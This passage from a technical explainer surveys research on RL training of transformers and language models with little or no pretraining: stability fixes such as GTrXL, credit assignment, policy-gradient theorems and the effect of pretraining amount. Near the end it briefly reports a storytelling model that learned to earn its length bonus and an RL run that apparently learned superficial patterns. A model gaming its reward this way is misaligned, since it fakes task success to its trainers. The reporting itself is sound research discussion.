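and r is the rank of the random changes, which is 1 in the cheapest version. For a matrix 4,096 wide, κ is about 17 million, so the program would need about 17 million random changes just to make the typical error as small as the gradient itself. Noisy estimates can still improve a network over many small steps, but ordinary pretraining gets the exact gradient for a batch at about three times the cost of prediction.

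Kaya and Hashemi tested their improved version on pretrained language models with up to 14 billion parameters. Sarkar and colleagues also used pretrained models when the task reward was for text, and in one of these runs a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME. The same group trained networks from random weights on task rewards in 16 games and control tasks, but those networks chose moves and did not write text.

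## Are transformers themselves unstable under RL from scratch?

The original transformer design can fail under RL on tasks that other networks learn from the same rewards. Changing the order of operations inside each layer fixes most of the problem, and GPT-2 and most later language models already have that change. The main evidence comes from *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (Parisotto, Song and colleagues, 2019), the DeepMind paper that Martin and colleagues cited when discussing fine-tuned GPT-2 models. Its agents move through 3D worlds and solve control tasks but write no text, so the results are relevant to network design and optimisation, and hardly at all to the search through a large vocabulary.

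### The tasks

DMLab-30 is a set of 30 tasks in a 3D world. At each step the agent sees a small image and picks one of 15 actions, such as moving forward or looking left, whereas GPT-2 picks from more than 50,000 tokens. Some tasks include a written instruction, which the agent reads but never answers in words.

Many of these tasks require memory. In another test, Memory Maze, the agent earns a reward for finding an apple and is then moved to a random place in the maze. An agent that remembers where the apple was can return to it quickly. RL researchers had usually given such agents an LSTM, a recurrent network with a fixed-size memory. Parisotto and colleagues used Transformer-XL instead. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that Transformer-XL caches its activations from earlier steps, so it can look back over a long window with a fixed amount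 of computation per step.

There were reasons to expect transformers to train poorly with RL. They can be hard to train even with supervised learning, so developers usually begin with a very small learning rate and raise it gradually. Parisotto and colleagues report that such measures did not seem to be enough for RL. They also cite work by Mishra and colleagues in which transformers could not solve even simple bandit problems.

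### Moving the normalisation

A transformer layer has two sub-blocks. The attention sub-block combines information from different time steps, and a small feed-forward network then processes each step separately. A residual connection adds each sub-block's input to its output. Layer normalisation then rescales the result so that its components have a standard mean and spread. If x is the input and f is the sub-block, the original design computes

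LayerNorm(x + f(x))

In a 12-layer network, the input goes through 24 of these normalisations before it reaches the output. The first change that Parisotto and colleagues made was to normalise only what enters the sub-block:

x + ReLU(f(LayerNorm(x)))

A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, keeps the new order from putting two linear operations in a row. The network now has an identity path from input to output, along which each sub-block only adds to the original vector x. Gradients can flow back along this path without passing through any normalisation.

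Parisotto and colleagues suggest that this helps because agents often need to learn reactive behaviour before memory is useful, such as learning to walk before learning to remember where they have been. If the sub-blocks' outputs are close to zero on average when training begins, the current observation reaches the output almost unchanged, so the agent's actions depend mainly on what it currently sees.

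A text generator that started this way would choose each token based mainly on the previous one. That would be a reasonable first step in pretraining, where a network can soon learn which words often follow each other, but it would help much less with a reward for complete correct answers.

### The gate

The second change replaces the residual connection with a gate. Its design comes from the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network similar to an LSTM. With x as the input and y as the sub-block's output after the ReLU, the gate computes

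r = σ(W₁y + U₁x)

z = σ(W₂y + U₂x − b)

h = tanh(W₃y + U₃(r ⊙ x))

g(x, y) = (1 − z) ⊙ x + z ⊙ h

The W and U terms are learned matrices. The function σ maps each number to between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component. The gate replaces a fraction z of the input with new content h, and r controls how much of the input goes into that new content.

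The number b determines how the gate behaves at the start of training. Parisotto and colleagues set it to 2. If the other terms begin near zero, z is then about 0.12 and the gate keeps 88% of x, whereas it would keep half with b = 0. A four-layer network has eight gates, so about 36% of the input would pass directly through all of them with b = 2, compared with 0.4% with b = 0. In ten runs of each version on Memory Maze, the four-layer networks with b = 2 learned much faster.

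This result fits the explanation about reactive behaviour but doesn't confirm it. An open path also helps gradients reach the early layers, which could speed up learning whether or not the task needed memory.

### What the changes achieved

For the main comparison, Parisotto and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on DMLab-30 for 10 billion environment steps. They chose a deep network to rule out having few layers as the reason for its stability. They trained it with V-MPO, an RL algorithm that builds a target policy favouring actions with better-than-expected results and moves the current policy partway towards it, using a KL constraint to limit the size of each update.

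The scores below are averages over the 30 tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a human scores 100. The last column comes from a separate test on Memory Maze, with 25 combinations of settings and random seeds for each network. A run counted as diverged if its training loss became infinite within two billion steps.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | DMLab-30 score | Memory Maze runs that diverged |
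|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, three layers | 9.25 | 99.3 | 0% |
| Transformer-XL, original order | 28.6 | 5.0 | 0% |
| Transformer-XL, reordered | 28.6 | 107.0 | 16% |
| Reordered, with a simpler gate on the sub-block's output | 34.9 | 112.8 | 12% |
| Reordered, with the GRU-style gate (GTrXL) | 66.4 | 117.6 | 0% |
| GTrXL at half the width | 22.4 | 111.5 | Not tested |

Reordering accounts for nearly all of the improvement, since it raised the score from 5.0 to 107.0 without adding parameters. The gate's further gain is only partly due to the network's greater size, since the half-width version still scored 111.5 with fewer parameters than the ungated networks. Most of GTrXL's advantage over the LSTM came from tasks that depend on memory.

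Another version supports the idea that the identity path matters. Its gate scaled down the input x but not the sub-block's output, partly closing the identity path that reordering had opened. This version scored only 51.2, with large differences between runs.

### Failing to learn without diverging

The original Transformer-XL never diverged in the 25 runs on Memory Maze, yet on DMLab-30 it scored barely better than a random policy. Its loss stayed finite while it failed to learn. The reordered network learned well but diverged in four of its 25 runs. Researchers often call both divergence and failure to learn instability. For example, *Graph Transformers and Stabilized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Parisotto and colleagues as finding that standard transformers are "often unstable", and describes this as a failure to converge to a useful policy.

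The original order may even protect against divergence, because each normalisation resets the size of the vector, whereas in the new order the sub-blocks keep adding to it. The evidence that the gate prevents divergence is weaker than it looks in the table. If the reordered and gated networks were equally likely to diverge, all four divergent runs among the 50 would still come from the same type of network about 11% of the time. But the gated network was more reliable in other ways. It was the only one to reach human performance on Memory Maze within two billion steps, and it did so in ten runs.

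When the reward curve stays flat but training doesn't diverge, the network itself may be at fault, or it may almost never earn a reward. The LSTM learned the same tasks with the same algorithm, so the rewards were sufficient and the problem was the original Transformer-XL.

The same reasoning applies to the attempts to train text generators from random weights. Ranzato and colleagues used recurrent networks, as did Martin and colleagues, and Tajwar and colleagues' image classifier was not a transformer either, so transformer instability cannot explain why plain RL failed in those experiments. Instability could be a second obstacle for a transformer that starts from random weights, but fixing it would not supply the missing learning signal.

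### Which design do language models use?

Parisotto and colleagues list the GPT-2 paper among earlier works that describe normalising before each sub-block. The transformer that scored 5.0 therefore differs from GPT-2 in the feature that mattered most, and current language models are closer to the one that scored 107.0. Normalising before each sub-block is now usual in RL too. *Graph Transformers and Stabilized Reinforcement Learning* uses it throughout a model that assigns routes in optical networks, on the grounds that it keeps gradients well behaved at the start of training and removes the need to raise the learning rate gradually.

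Later experiments support the reordering more clearly than the gate. In *Memory Gym*, Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues (2023) trained Transformer-XL with PPO on memory games. When they normalised after each sub-block, the gradients vanished. Adding the gate gave equal or worse results and took more computation. The test was preliminary, with little tuning, and the original experiments used V-MPO rather than PPO, so the gate may still help in other settings.

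*A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Kachaev, Zelezetsky et al., 2025) also trained transformers without gates. Its small GPT-2-style networks started from random weights and learned to control simulated robots. They generally matched or beat simpler networks, and they beat GTrXL on most of the tasks where the paper compared the two. They had only one layer and saw only the last ten steps, which makes them much easier to train than Parisotto and colleagues' 12-layer agents.

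One failure that looked like transformer instability came from sharing a network between the policy, or actor, and the critic that many RL algorithms train alongside it. When both updated the same transformer, Kachaev and colleagues saw the gradients grow to extreme values and performance collapse. Training was stable when the actor and critic had separate transformers, or when the critic's updates did not change the shared one. A plain feed-forward network had the same problem when shared, so attention was not the cause.

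### Collapse during long runs

Normalising first does not prevent every failure. In *AMAGO*, Grigsby, Fan and Zhu (2023) trained transformers on stored records of earlier attempts, which an algorithm can reuse many times. Ordinary transformers that normalised first still collapsed in long runs, sometimes before they had finished improving. Grigsby and colleagues could not get existing fixes for transformers in RL, including one based on carefully chosen initial weights, to work in this setting.

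They traced much of the problem to attention entropy collapse. Attention gives each earlier step a weight, and the weights sum to one. An RL agent may need to recall only one particular step, so training pushes that step's weight towards 1 by making the underlying scores very large. The weights then hardly respond to further changes in the scores, because a small change in a step's score changes its weight a in proportion to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when a is 0.999.

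Grigsby and colleagues added more normalisation, limited the size of the vectors from which attention computes its scores, and replaced ReLU with a variant whose gradient is never zero. A simpler version of their agent, without these and some other changes, collapsed on nine of 39 memory tasks. The full agent stayed stable in more than 120 runs. *TQL* (2026) also aims to prevent attention collapse, in transformers that estimate the value of actions.

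Grigsby and colleagues point out that language modelling requires a network to learn many different patterns over time, whereas an RL task may reward a single precise one. Pretraining could therefore make this kind of collapse less likely. A text generator trained from scratch on one narrow task would not have to learn such a variety of patterns.

### Better memory, but little help with delayed rewards

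Making a transformer stable doesn't solve credit assignment, the problem of working out which early actions led to a late reward. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) separated this problem from memory and measured it by the number of steps before the best action starts to earn more than the alternatives. If the only reward comes at the end, that number is the length of the whole episode, which for a text generator is the length of the output in tokens.

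One test used a long corridor that ends in a junction. A signal tells the agent which way to turn, and small penalties for falling behind keep it moving along the corridor. In the passive version, the agent sees the signal at the start and only has to remember it. A transformer with GPT-2's architecture solved this task in corridors up to 1,500 steps long, while LSTMs began to fail at 250.

In the active version, the agent starts one step to the right of the signal, so it must first step left, away from the junction. That step pays off only at the end. Both networks failed when the episode lasted 250 steps. The transformer could remember a signal for that long, and the agents did reach the junction, so the difficulty was learning that the first step mattered. Adding layers helped with delays of up to about 100 steps but not with longer ones.

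Ni and colleagues used a form of Q-learning in this experiment, which passes information about the reward back through the episode one step at a time. A policy gradient instead gives every token the same multiplier, so their result doesn't establish a limit for text generators. It does show that attention over a long history doesn't solve credit assignment by itself.

The same paper found that transformers needed more experience than LSTMs on most of a set of robot-control tasks that required only short memories. Pleines and colleagues also found that the transformer did worse in some of their games. In one, the agent watches a series of movement commands and then carries them out in order. When the series kept growing, a GRU network learned to follow about 115 commands on average, while the transformer learned to follow only 17.

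On the fixed-length games, the transformer completed an average of 56% of each task when it learned from reward alone, compared with 83% for the GRU. The transformer averaged 99% when it also learned to reconstruct the current image. Reconstruction gives the network something to learn at every step, even when it earns no reward, much as next-token prediction does in pretraining.

### The cost of acting with a transformer

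Transformers may need fewer steps than an LSTM and still take longer to train. *Efficient Transformers in Reinforcement Learning using Actor-Learner Distillation* (Parisotto and Salakhutdinov, 2021) compared a four-layer transformer (GTrXL) with a small LSTM on a maze that tests memory. The transformer needed far fewer steps, but it was more than 15 times slower at choosing actions, and the LSTM learned faster in elapsed time. The processor that updated the transformer spent most of its time waiting for new experience.

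They solved this by using both networks. A small LSTM acts in the maze, the transformer learns from the results by RL, and the LSTM continually learns to imitate the transformer. On the maze, this combination needed few steps and took less time than any alternative they tested.

The factor of 15 doesn't carry over directly to language models, because the agents in this experiment ran on CPUs, while language models generate many texts in parallel on GPUs. Generation is still the slowest part of most RL on language models, and a smaller network could in principle produce the rollouts for a larger one. But with random weights, the small network would fail to find correct answers, just as the large one does.

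### Instability in large pretrained models

RL on large pretrained models can also become unstable, but typically after the model has started to improve. In *Scaling Up RL*, for example, training suddenly collapsed, then recovered without any change to the network's design.

Numerical errors are one possible cause of instability. Developers often use one program to generate rollouts and another to compute gradients, and the two can give slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update then treats the text as if a slightly different policy had written it. If the errors all went in the same direction, a difference of 0.1% per token would change the probability of a 10,000-token output by a factor of about 22,000.

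The critic can also cause problems, which GRPO avoids by not using one. For models with little pretraining, the random seed may also affect whether RL succeeds.

When a large model collapses, its developers can return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and try again with different settings. This doesn't help a language model that started from random weights and has not yet earned a reward, because none of its earlier checkpoints could do the task either.

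## What has been proved about when policy gradient can start learning?

Policy gradient provably learns in a reasonable time if the starting model already succeeds fairly often, or if it has a little relevant skill and enough of the training problems are easy. For a model that picks every token at random, the proven learning time grows exponentially with the length of the answer. The theorems differ mainly in what they assume the starting model can do, and nearly all are about models far simpler than a working language model.

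### Starting from uniform guesses

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, assume the least. They freeze the network's internal features and train only the last layer, which turns those features into next-token scores. Each prompt has one correct answer of N tokens from a vocabulary of k, and only that exact answer earns a reward. They also assume that some setting of the last layer scores every correct token above every alternative by a margin of at least γ.

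With rollouts from a uniform policy, a version of REINFORCE then makes at most about

k^N/γ²

mistakes, ignoring logarithmic factors. A supervised learner in the same setting makes about 1/γ² mistakes. A uniform policy needs about k^N attempts to find one correct answer, and each one it finds does the work of one supervised example. For the five-token answer from a vocabulary of 50,000, k^N is 3 × 10²³. This is the slow start that follows from ∇J = p ∇log p, now with a guarantee that learning does eventually happen.

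In the worst case, every method that receives one pass/fail score per prompt makes at least about k^N/(γ²N) mistakes, so no baseline or update rule removes the exponential dependence on N. Real tasks may be easier, for instance if many different answers count as correct.

The same paper shows that if a pretrained model writes the correct answer to a prompt with probability α, the number of scored attempts it needs grows with 1/α instead of k^N. The average error over many prompts depends on the hardest ones. If the model does no better than uniform guessing on 10% of prompts, RL can bring the error down towards 10% with relatively few attempts, but going well below that can again take about k^N. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the base model barrier.

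If a checker reports after every token whether the answer is still correct, the exponential k^N provably falls to Nk, but such a checker needs access to the correct answer token by token. For more realistic models, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists as an open question when pass/fail rewards are enough and when a model needs richer supervision.

The theorem's least realistic assumption is that the features are frozen. They have to separate right tokens from wrong ones by the margin γ before training begins. A random network's features might do so only by a tiny margin, which would make 1/γ² very large. In practice, training also changes the features, and the theorem does not cover that case.

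### A slight preference for the right direction

Including easy problems in training can replace an exponential search with a much shorter one. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues prove this for one task in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026). The prompt lists the links of two separate chains, each with n points, and names one point as the start. The model writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain. The reward is 1 if that chain contains the start, and 0 otherwise. If the chains are A→B→C and D→E→F and the start is A, writing "B, C" earns the reward and "E, F" does not.

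The reward does not depend on the points in between, but under a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can reliably name the right end in a single step once the chains are long enough. Such a transformer can succeed by following the links one at a time or, less efficiently, by wandering back and forth along the correct chain.

The theorems concern a transformer with a single attention layer and no softmax inside the attention. When some training problems start close to the end of a chain, policy gradient teaches this model to follow the links. Let c be the share of problems that start within some fixed number of steps of the end. After a training time of

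t = O(n² c⁻¹ ε⁻²)

the model moves forward with a probability of at least 1 − ε at every step, even on problems that need more steps than any in training. Doubling the length of the chains multiplies this bound by four, and halving the share of easy problems doubles it. The proof also requires all the other training problems to start far from the end, but Ran-Milo and colleagues think this condition is unnecessary, since their experiments worked without it.

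If every problem starts far from the end, at a distance of at least some fixed fraction of the chain, the model hardly changes for an exponentially long time. For every time

t < ε² e^(κn)

the probability of any set of outputs stays within ε of its starting value. The constant κ is positive and does not depend on n.

Rewards are not rare in this task. A model that wanders at random must stop at one of two ends, so it is right about half the time. The gradient vanishes because the reward hardly depends on what the model does at any one step. The proof splits rollouts by whether they contain a long jump to a distant point, possibly on the other chain. After such a jump, symmetry makes both ends equally likely. If h is the chance of at least one long jump and S₀ is the success rate without one, the overall success rate is

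S = (1 − h) S₀ + h/2

If each step has a 10% chance of a long jump, a rollout of five steps contains no long jumps 59% of the time, so good steps visibly affect the reward. A rollout of 100 steps contains none only about 0.003% of the time. Its success rate is therefore almost exactly one half, and slightly improving any single step barely changes it.

The bound by Razin and colleagues implies that the gradient must be small if the reward hardly varies. This case shows that the gradient can also be tiny when the reward varies as much as a pass/fail reward can.

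### What if the two-chain model starts with random weights?

The proof by Ran-Milo and colleagues does not cover a random start, because it assumes that the model's first step is more likely to go forward than backward by a fixed amount. They label this assumption "pretraining". Nothing biases a random network toward either direction. They also assume exact gradients, train only the attention weights, and fix the remaining weights so that attending to a link raises the scores of the two points it joins. The model can output only points, and never the same one twice in a row.

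In experiments without these simplifications, they trained both weight matrices with REINFORCE from random values with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁸, so the model at first gave all tokens nearly the same probability. With starts spread evenly along the chain, accuracy was 100% for chains of four and eight points and 99.3% for chains of 12. On the longest chains, the model followed the links directly in 94.2% of test problems. Another model, trained only on starts within four steps of the end, solved every test problem, including those that needed 11 steps.

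These runs started without pretraining and used only a pass/fail reward, but their search was small. With chains of 12 points, the vocabulary has 600 tokens, one for each point and each possible link, and a rollout can contain up to 13 tokens. A uniform policy would reach the right end about 2% of the time, which gives about 1,000 successes per update with batches of 50,000. When a problem starts one step from the end, some of those successes consist of only the right step.

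Ran-Milo and colleagues then tested the role of easy problems on pretrained language models. Each problem was a shuffled list of equations over 15 variables, each equal to 0 or 1, and the model had to find the value of one of them. The difficulty level is the number of variables on the longest chain of dependencies leading to the answer. They trained the models with GRPO for 800 steps and tested them on level 15, the hardest.

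| Levels in training | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the hardest, 15 | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| A mixture up to 15 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| A mixture up to 10 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so training on the hardest problems alone taught the models almost nothing, even though they must have been rewarded about half the time. The mixture's greater variety does not explain the difference, because Qwen scored 96.8% after training on levels 5, 10 and 15 but 52.9% after training on levels 13, 14 and 15. Training only on very simple problems also failed to prepare the models for the hardest level.

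Both language models could already read equations and do arithmetic. A randomly initialized network would also have to learn these skills from the reward, and it could not learn them one at a time, even on the easiest level.

### Starting with single-step skills

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, assume a more capable starting model. The prompt gives a starting state and L operations, which the model must apply in order, like a list of turns on a puzzle cube. One part of the network can already carry out any single operation almost perfectly, and it stays frozen. The attention weights start at zero, so the model attends equally to all L operations. Through RL, the model has to learn which operation to use at each step, and it is rewarded only for reaching the correct final state.

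Policy gradient provably succeeds on problems of length L up to a constant, C, in a number of updates that is polynomial in the number of states, d. C measures how strongly the frozen part of the model responds to the right operation. When L exceeds 2C, the gradient at the start of training is at most of order d^(−Ω(L)), so it shrinks exponentially as L grows. Huang and colleagues call this an exponentially flat region.

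The barrier comes from diluted attention. At the start, each operation receives a share 1/L of the attention, and the state it leads to gets a weight of d^(C/L). States that no operation leads to have a weight of about 1 each. The model chooses a state with a probability proportional to its weight. As an illustration, take 10,000 states and C = 10:

- With five operations, each of the five candidate states has a weight of 10⁸. The model takes the correct step about 20% of the time, and all five steps are correct in about one rollout in 3,000.
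- With 25 operations, each candidate has a weight of only about 40, while the thousands of unrelated states have a combined weight of about 10,000. The model takes the correct step about 0.4% of the time, and the chance of 25 correct steps is about 10⁻⁶¹.

The model still earns a reward on the longer problem about once in 10,000 rollouts, roughly a third as often as on the short problem, because it sometimes ends in the right state by luck. Almost none of these successes come from correct steps, so the model learns nothing from them about which operation to use.

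Supervised training on each intermediate state avoids the flat region because it gives the model a separate target for every step. The proof covers lengths up to a power of log d, which can be well beyond the limit for RL.

A mixture of lengths helps RL because the same attention weights serve both short and long problems. Once attention has begun to focus, the gradient for length L is proportional to

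Δ^L (1 − Δ)

where Δ is roughly the probability of a correct step. If Δ is 0.5, Δ^L is about 0.03 for five steps and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for 45 steps. Practice on short problems raises Δ, and at Δ = 0.95 even the 45-step problem has a value of about 0.1. Rewards on longer problems then start to appear.

The wait before a model earns reward on longer problems depends on the size of the jump in length. If the next length is far greater, the model must first solve the short problems almost perfectly. Huang and colleagues prove that the wait is then proportional to d^(C−1), leaving out factors that do not depend on the jump. If each length is only R times the previous one, with R a constant, the exponent falls by at least C²/(C + R). With C = 10 and lengths that double, it falls from 9 to at most about 0.7. These results fit the long flat stretch and sudden rise that Sun and colleagues saw on their robot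 puzzles, although their model and task were much more complex.

Experiments with 96 states followed the same pattern. A model trained only on problems with five operations learned to solve them, while models trained only on problems with 15 or 45 operations made little progress. When training combined problems of 5, 15 and 45 operations, progress spread from the shorter problems to the longer ones. When it combined only 5 and 35, accuracy on the longer problems stayed near zero. Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to multiply numbers. It passed 90% accuracy within 100 updates when trained on three-digit or four-digit numbers, but when trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy was still zero after 1,000 updates.

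A random network lacks the frozen skill of applying an operation. Even if its attention found the right operation, the network would move to an arbitrary state, so choosing that operation would earn no more reward. The task also varies difficulty in only one way, since longer problems need more steps but no new skills. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hard problems in practice may also require rarer basic skills.

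### Coverage as a requirement

Other theorems describe the starting model by its coverage, which is how much probability it gives to good answers before RL begins. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) measure it by the largest value of

π*(y)/π_ref(y)

over all answers y, where π_ref is the starting model and π* is the best policy under a KL penalty. This number, the coverage coefficient, is roughly how many samples the starting model needs to produce one good answer by chance, so a large value means poor coverage.

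They prove that poor coverage makes learning slow for any algorithm that can get answers only by sampling from the starting model or versions of it. In the worst case, the algorithm has to do one of two things: request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible answers, or draw a number of samples of at least the order of

min(coverage coefficient, e^(1/(2β)))

where β is the weight of the KL penalty and the model has enough features. The proof hides one good answer among many. An algorithm can look for it by trying different settings of the weights, which takes exponentially many attempts in the number of features, or by sampling until the answer turns up.

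The obstacle is computation rather than a shortage of feedback. Foster and colleagues point to an existing method that needs only a moderate number of rewards, however poor the coverage, because it carefully chooses which answers to score. But nobody knows how to choose those answers efficiently, and the theorem shows that any method in this framework would need many samples to find them.

With a random starting model and one correct five-token answer, the coverage coefficient can reach about 3 × 10²³. A strong KL penalty (a large coefficient β) makes it smaller, but only by making the goal easier. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the correct answer's probability by at most e^(1/β), so it gives that answer less than a 50% chance unless β is below about 1/54.

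Like Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, Foster and colleagues assume a linear model over fixed features. Foster and colleagues' lower bound is for the worst case, and they show that coverage of each next token is enough under a further assumption about the best policy. A random model has reasonable coverage of each next token, because it gives every token a probability of about 1/50,000. But its features would also have to represent the best choice after every unfinished answer, which is much of what a network normally learns in pretraining.

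### How pretraining provides coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why predicting text gives a model good coverage. They define the coverage profile of a model π̂ as

Cov_N = P[π(y)/π̂(y) ≥ N]

where y is an answer drawn from a better distribution π, such as the training text. It is the share of answers that the model makes at least N times too rare, so a lower value is better.

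Chen and colleagues prove that a low value of their coverage measure is both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed. Best-of-N samples about N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The proof does not extend to RL methods like GRPO, for which they write only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary".

Next-token prediction improves coverage because of the logarithm in its loss. If a model gives a training text a probability N times too low, its loss on that text rises by log N. A model that underestimated many texts this way would have a high total loss, so training would favour a different model. The guarantee on coverage improves in proportion to the amount of training text. For simple model classes, it barely depends on the length of the answers, whereas the total prediction error over an answer can grow with every token. In an experiment on a graph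 task, coverage got worse late in training while the prediction error continued to fall.

In the five-token example, a uniform model makes the correct answer 3 × 10²³ times too rare, so Cov_N equals 1, its worst possible value, for every N up to that number. The theorem guarantees nothing for a model that has seen no text. It also assumes that the training text already contains good answers reasonably often and that some setting of the model's weights would match the text's distribution exactly.

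Good coverage does not guarantee that policy gradient will be fast. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a problem in which the starting policy has good coverage and the gradients are exact, but policy gradient needs a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε to get within ε of the best reward and stay there. The policy has a separate parameter for each answer, so the model's design does not cause the slowness, and a KL penalty does not help. The paper also describes an earlier proof that policy gradient can stay near a wrong answer for a time inversely proportional to the best answer's initial probability.

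### Starting with rare worked examples

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) assumes the most help from text. In its task, parity, the model is given d numbers, each +1 or −1, and has to write their product. A share m of the training texts show the running product step by step, and the rest give only the final answer. Neural networks can easily learn to compute the product step by step, but learning to do it in one step is very hard.

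Next-token prediction therefore produces a model that writes a long, correct solution with probability about m and otherwise makes a short guess, which is right half the time. If m is below one third, picking the most likely token at each step always produces a short guess, so the model's accuracy is no better than chance.

RL then raises the share of long solutions, because they are always right and guesses are not. The proof uses a simple form of RL that trains the model on its own successful outputs. Among those outputs, the share of long solutions is

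m/(m + (1 − m)/2) = 2m/(1 + m)

which means that the odds of a long solution double in each round. Starting from m = 1%, six rounds take the share past one third, and the model then solves every problem. Even from one in a million, it would take only 19 rounds.

The difficulty is finding the long solutions. Each round has to sample enough of them to learn from, so the proof requires that they aren't exponentially rare. A model that chooses randomly among +1, −1 and an end token would write the full solution for 50 numbers with probability about 5 × 10⁻²⁵, but it would write one correct number and stop about 11% of the time. RL would probably teach it to give short guesses, which earn a reward half the time, long before it found a worked solution.

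The proof also uses a simplified model, with a separate linear predictor for each position, and a simplified reward, which checks every step of a long solution. Tsilivis and colleagues got similar results with real transformers and a reward for the final answer alone. When the task had 50 numbers and a quarter of the texts contained long solutions, accuracy was still at chance after next-token prediction on millions of examples, but rose to 100% after a short period of RL. RL sometimes failed when it began too early in pretraining.

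They saw a clearer failure when they trained GPT-2-style networks to multiply seven-digit numbers using texts of which only 10% showed full working. Next-token prediction did not teach the network to use the working in any of three runs, and RL could not make up for it.

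## How much pretraining is enough for RL to work?

The amount of pretraining RL needs depends on the task and on how closely the pretraining text resembles it. RL has improved a small model's grade-school maths after only four billion tokens of pretraining, about 1/3,700 of the amount used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but a fifth of those four billion tokens were mathematics. A larger model pretrained mostly on web pages gained little from RL after 462 billion tokens, though it also received far less RL.

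### RL after four billion tokens

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint, they ran RL alone, supervised training on worked solutions, and supervised training followed by RL, each until results stopped improving. For RL they used GRPO with 32 rollouts per question. A correct final answer earned the full reward, and the correct format alone earned 0.1.

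On GSM8K, RL raised the accuracy of the checkpoint pretrained on four billion tokens from about 2% to about 18%. From ten billion tokens onwards, RL alone matched supervised training followed by RL on single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) and beat supervised training alone. These supervised runs used one worked solution per question. When they used all the available solutions, about 23 per question, supervised training followed by RL had the best pass@1, and supervised training alone beat RL when the model had 8 or 32 attempts.

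If each answer had a 2% chance of being right on every question, about 48% of the groups of 32 answers would contain a right one. The actual share was probably smaller, because some questions are harder than others and the 2% came from prompts that included eight solved examples.

The experiment shows that RL can begin 8% of the way through this pretraining run. It doesn't show that RL could have replaced that first 8%, because no run started RL from zero pretraining tokens.

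### Runs that failed

Between four and ten billion tokens of pretraining, RL worked with some random seeds and failed with others. According to a blog post on an earlier version of the study, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), the researchers ran four seeds on these early checkpoints and reported the best one. The 18% therefore shows what RL can achieve at that point, and a typical run would do worse.

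The training reward did not reveal failure. After four billion tokens of pretraining, a successful RL run and a failed one had nearly identical reward curves. On held-out questions, the failed run's reward reached only about 0.1, all of it for format. Its pass@1 on GSM8K barely rose, and its pass@32 fell. The blog post suggests that RL sometimes learns superficial patterns when it starts this early in pretraining. The failed run may also have memorised answers to the training questions, each of which could appear up to ten times. By ten billion tokens, the differences between seeds had disappeared. The storytelling model pretrained on 20 million words failed in a similar way, learning to earn its length bonus.

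### Five rollouts or 64?

Sampling more answers to each question is an obvious remedy when a model rarely succeeds. Bansal and colleagues compared 5 rollouts per question with 64. To imitate an early checkpoint, they selected 10,000 questions that their test model answered correctly at most 8 times in 64. They compared these with an easier set that it answered correctly at least 16 times.

The model needed fewer questions to reach a given accuracy with 64 rollouts, but less compute with five, especially on the hard questions. Both settings ended at about the same accuracy.

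Suppose each rollout succeeds with probability p = 1/64. A group of 64 rollouts on one question then contains at least one success about 63% of the time. Splitting the same 64 rollouts into groups of five would cover about 13 questions, and on average about one of those groups would contain a success. A second or third success on the same question probably teaches the model less than a first success on another.

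For a much smaller p, the total number of rollouts matters more than how the program groups them.

### Harder problems need more relevant text

RL did less well on MATH, a set of competition problems. It raised the checkpoints' scores by 5 to 10 percentage points, according to the blog post, but never matched supervised training.

In the later paper, Bansal and colleagues tested two remedies. They first pretrained a model with four billion parameters on the same text. It scored higher before RL, but RL improved it no more than it had improved the smaller model. They then returned to one billion parameters and added ten billion tokens, mostly maths, to the pretraining text. RL now produced much larger gains and matched supervised training alone, but it still did worse than supervised training followed by RL. Some of the added text was worked solutions to MATH-style problems, so pretraining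 now supplied part of what the supervised stage had supplied before.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled the pretraining text more tightly. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on ten billion tokens of computer-generated word problems, so they knew exactly what each model had been trained on. They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations and counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct.

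Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, after which it could solve nearly all problems of that length within 128 attempts (pass@128). It solved some with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on that range and on the longer problems. RL on problems with 17 to 20 operations stalled because the model almost never earned a reward. Whichever range they used for RL, pass@1 improved on problems with 2 to 10 operations, but pass@128 did not. They argue that this reconciles the two sides of the sharpening dispute, since RL extends a model's abilities only on problems it can just about solve.

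Bansal and colleagues also found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally did better after it. Applying RL directly to a checkpoint raised pass@32 on GSM8K, whereas applying it after supervised training lowered pass@32 slightly.

### A small amount of the right text

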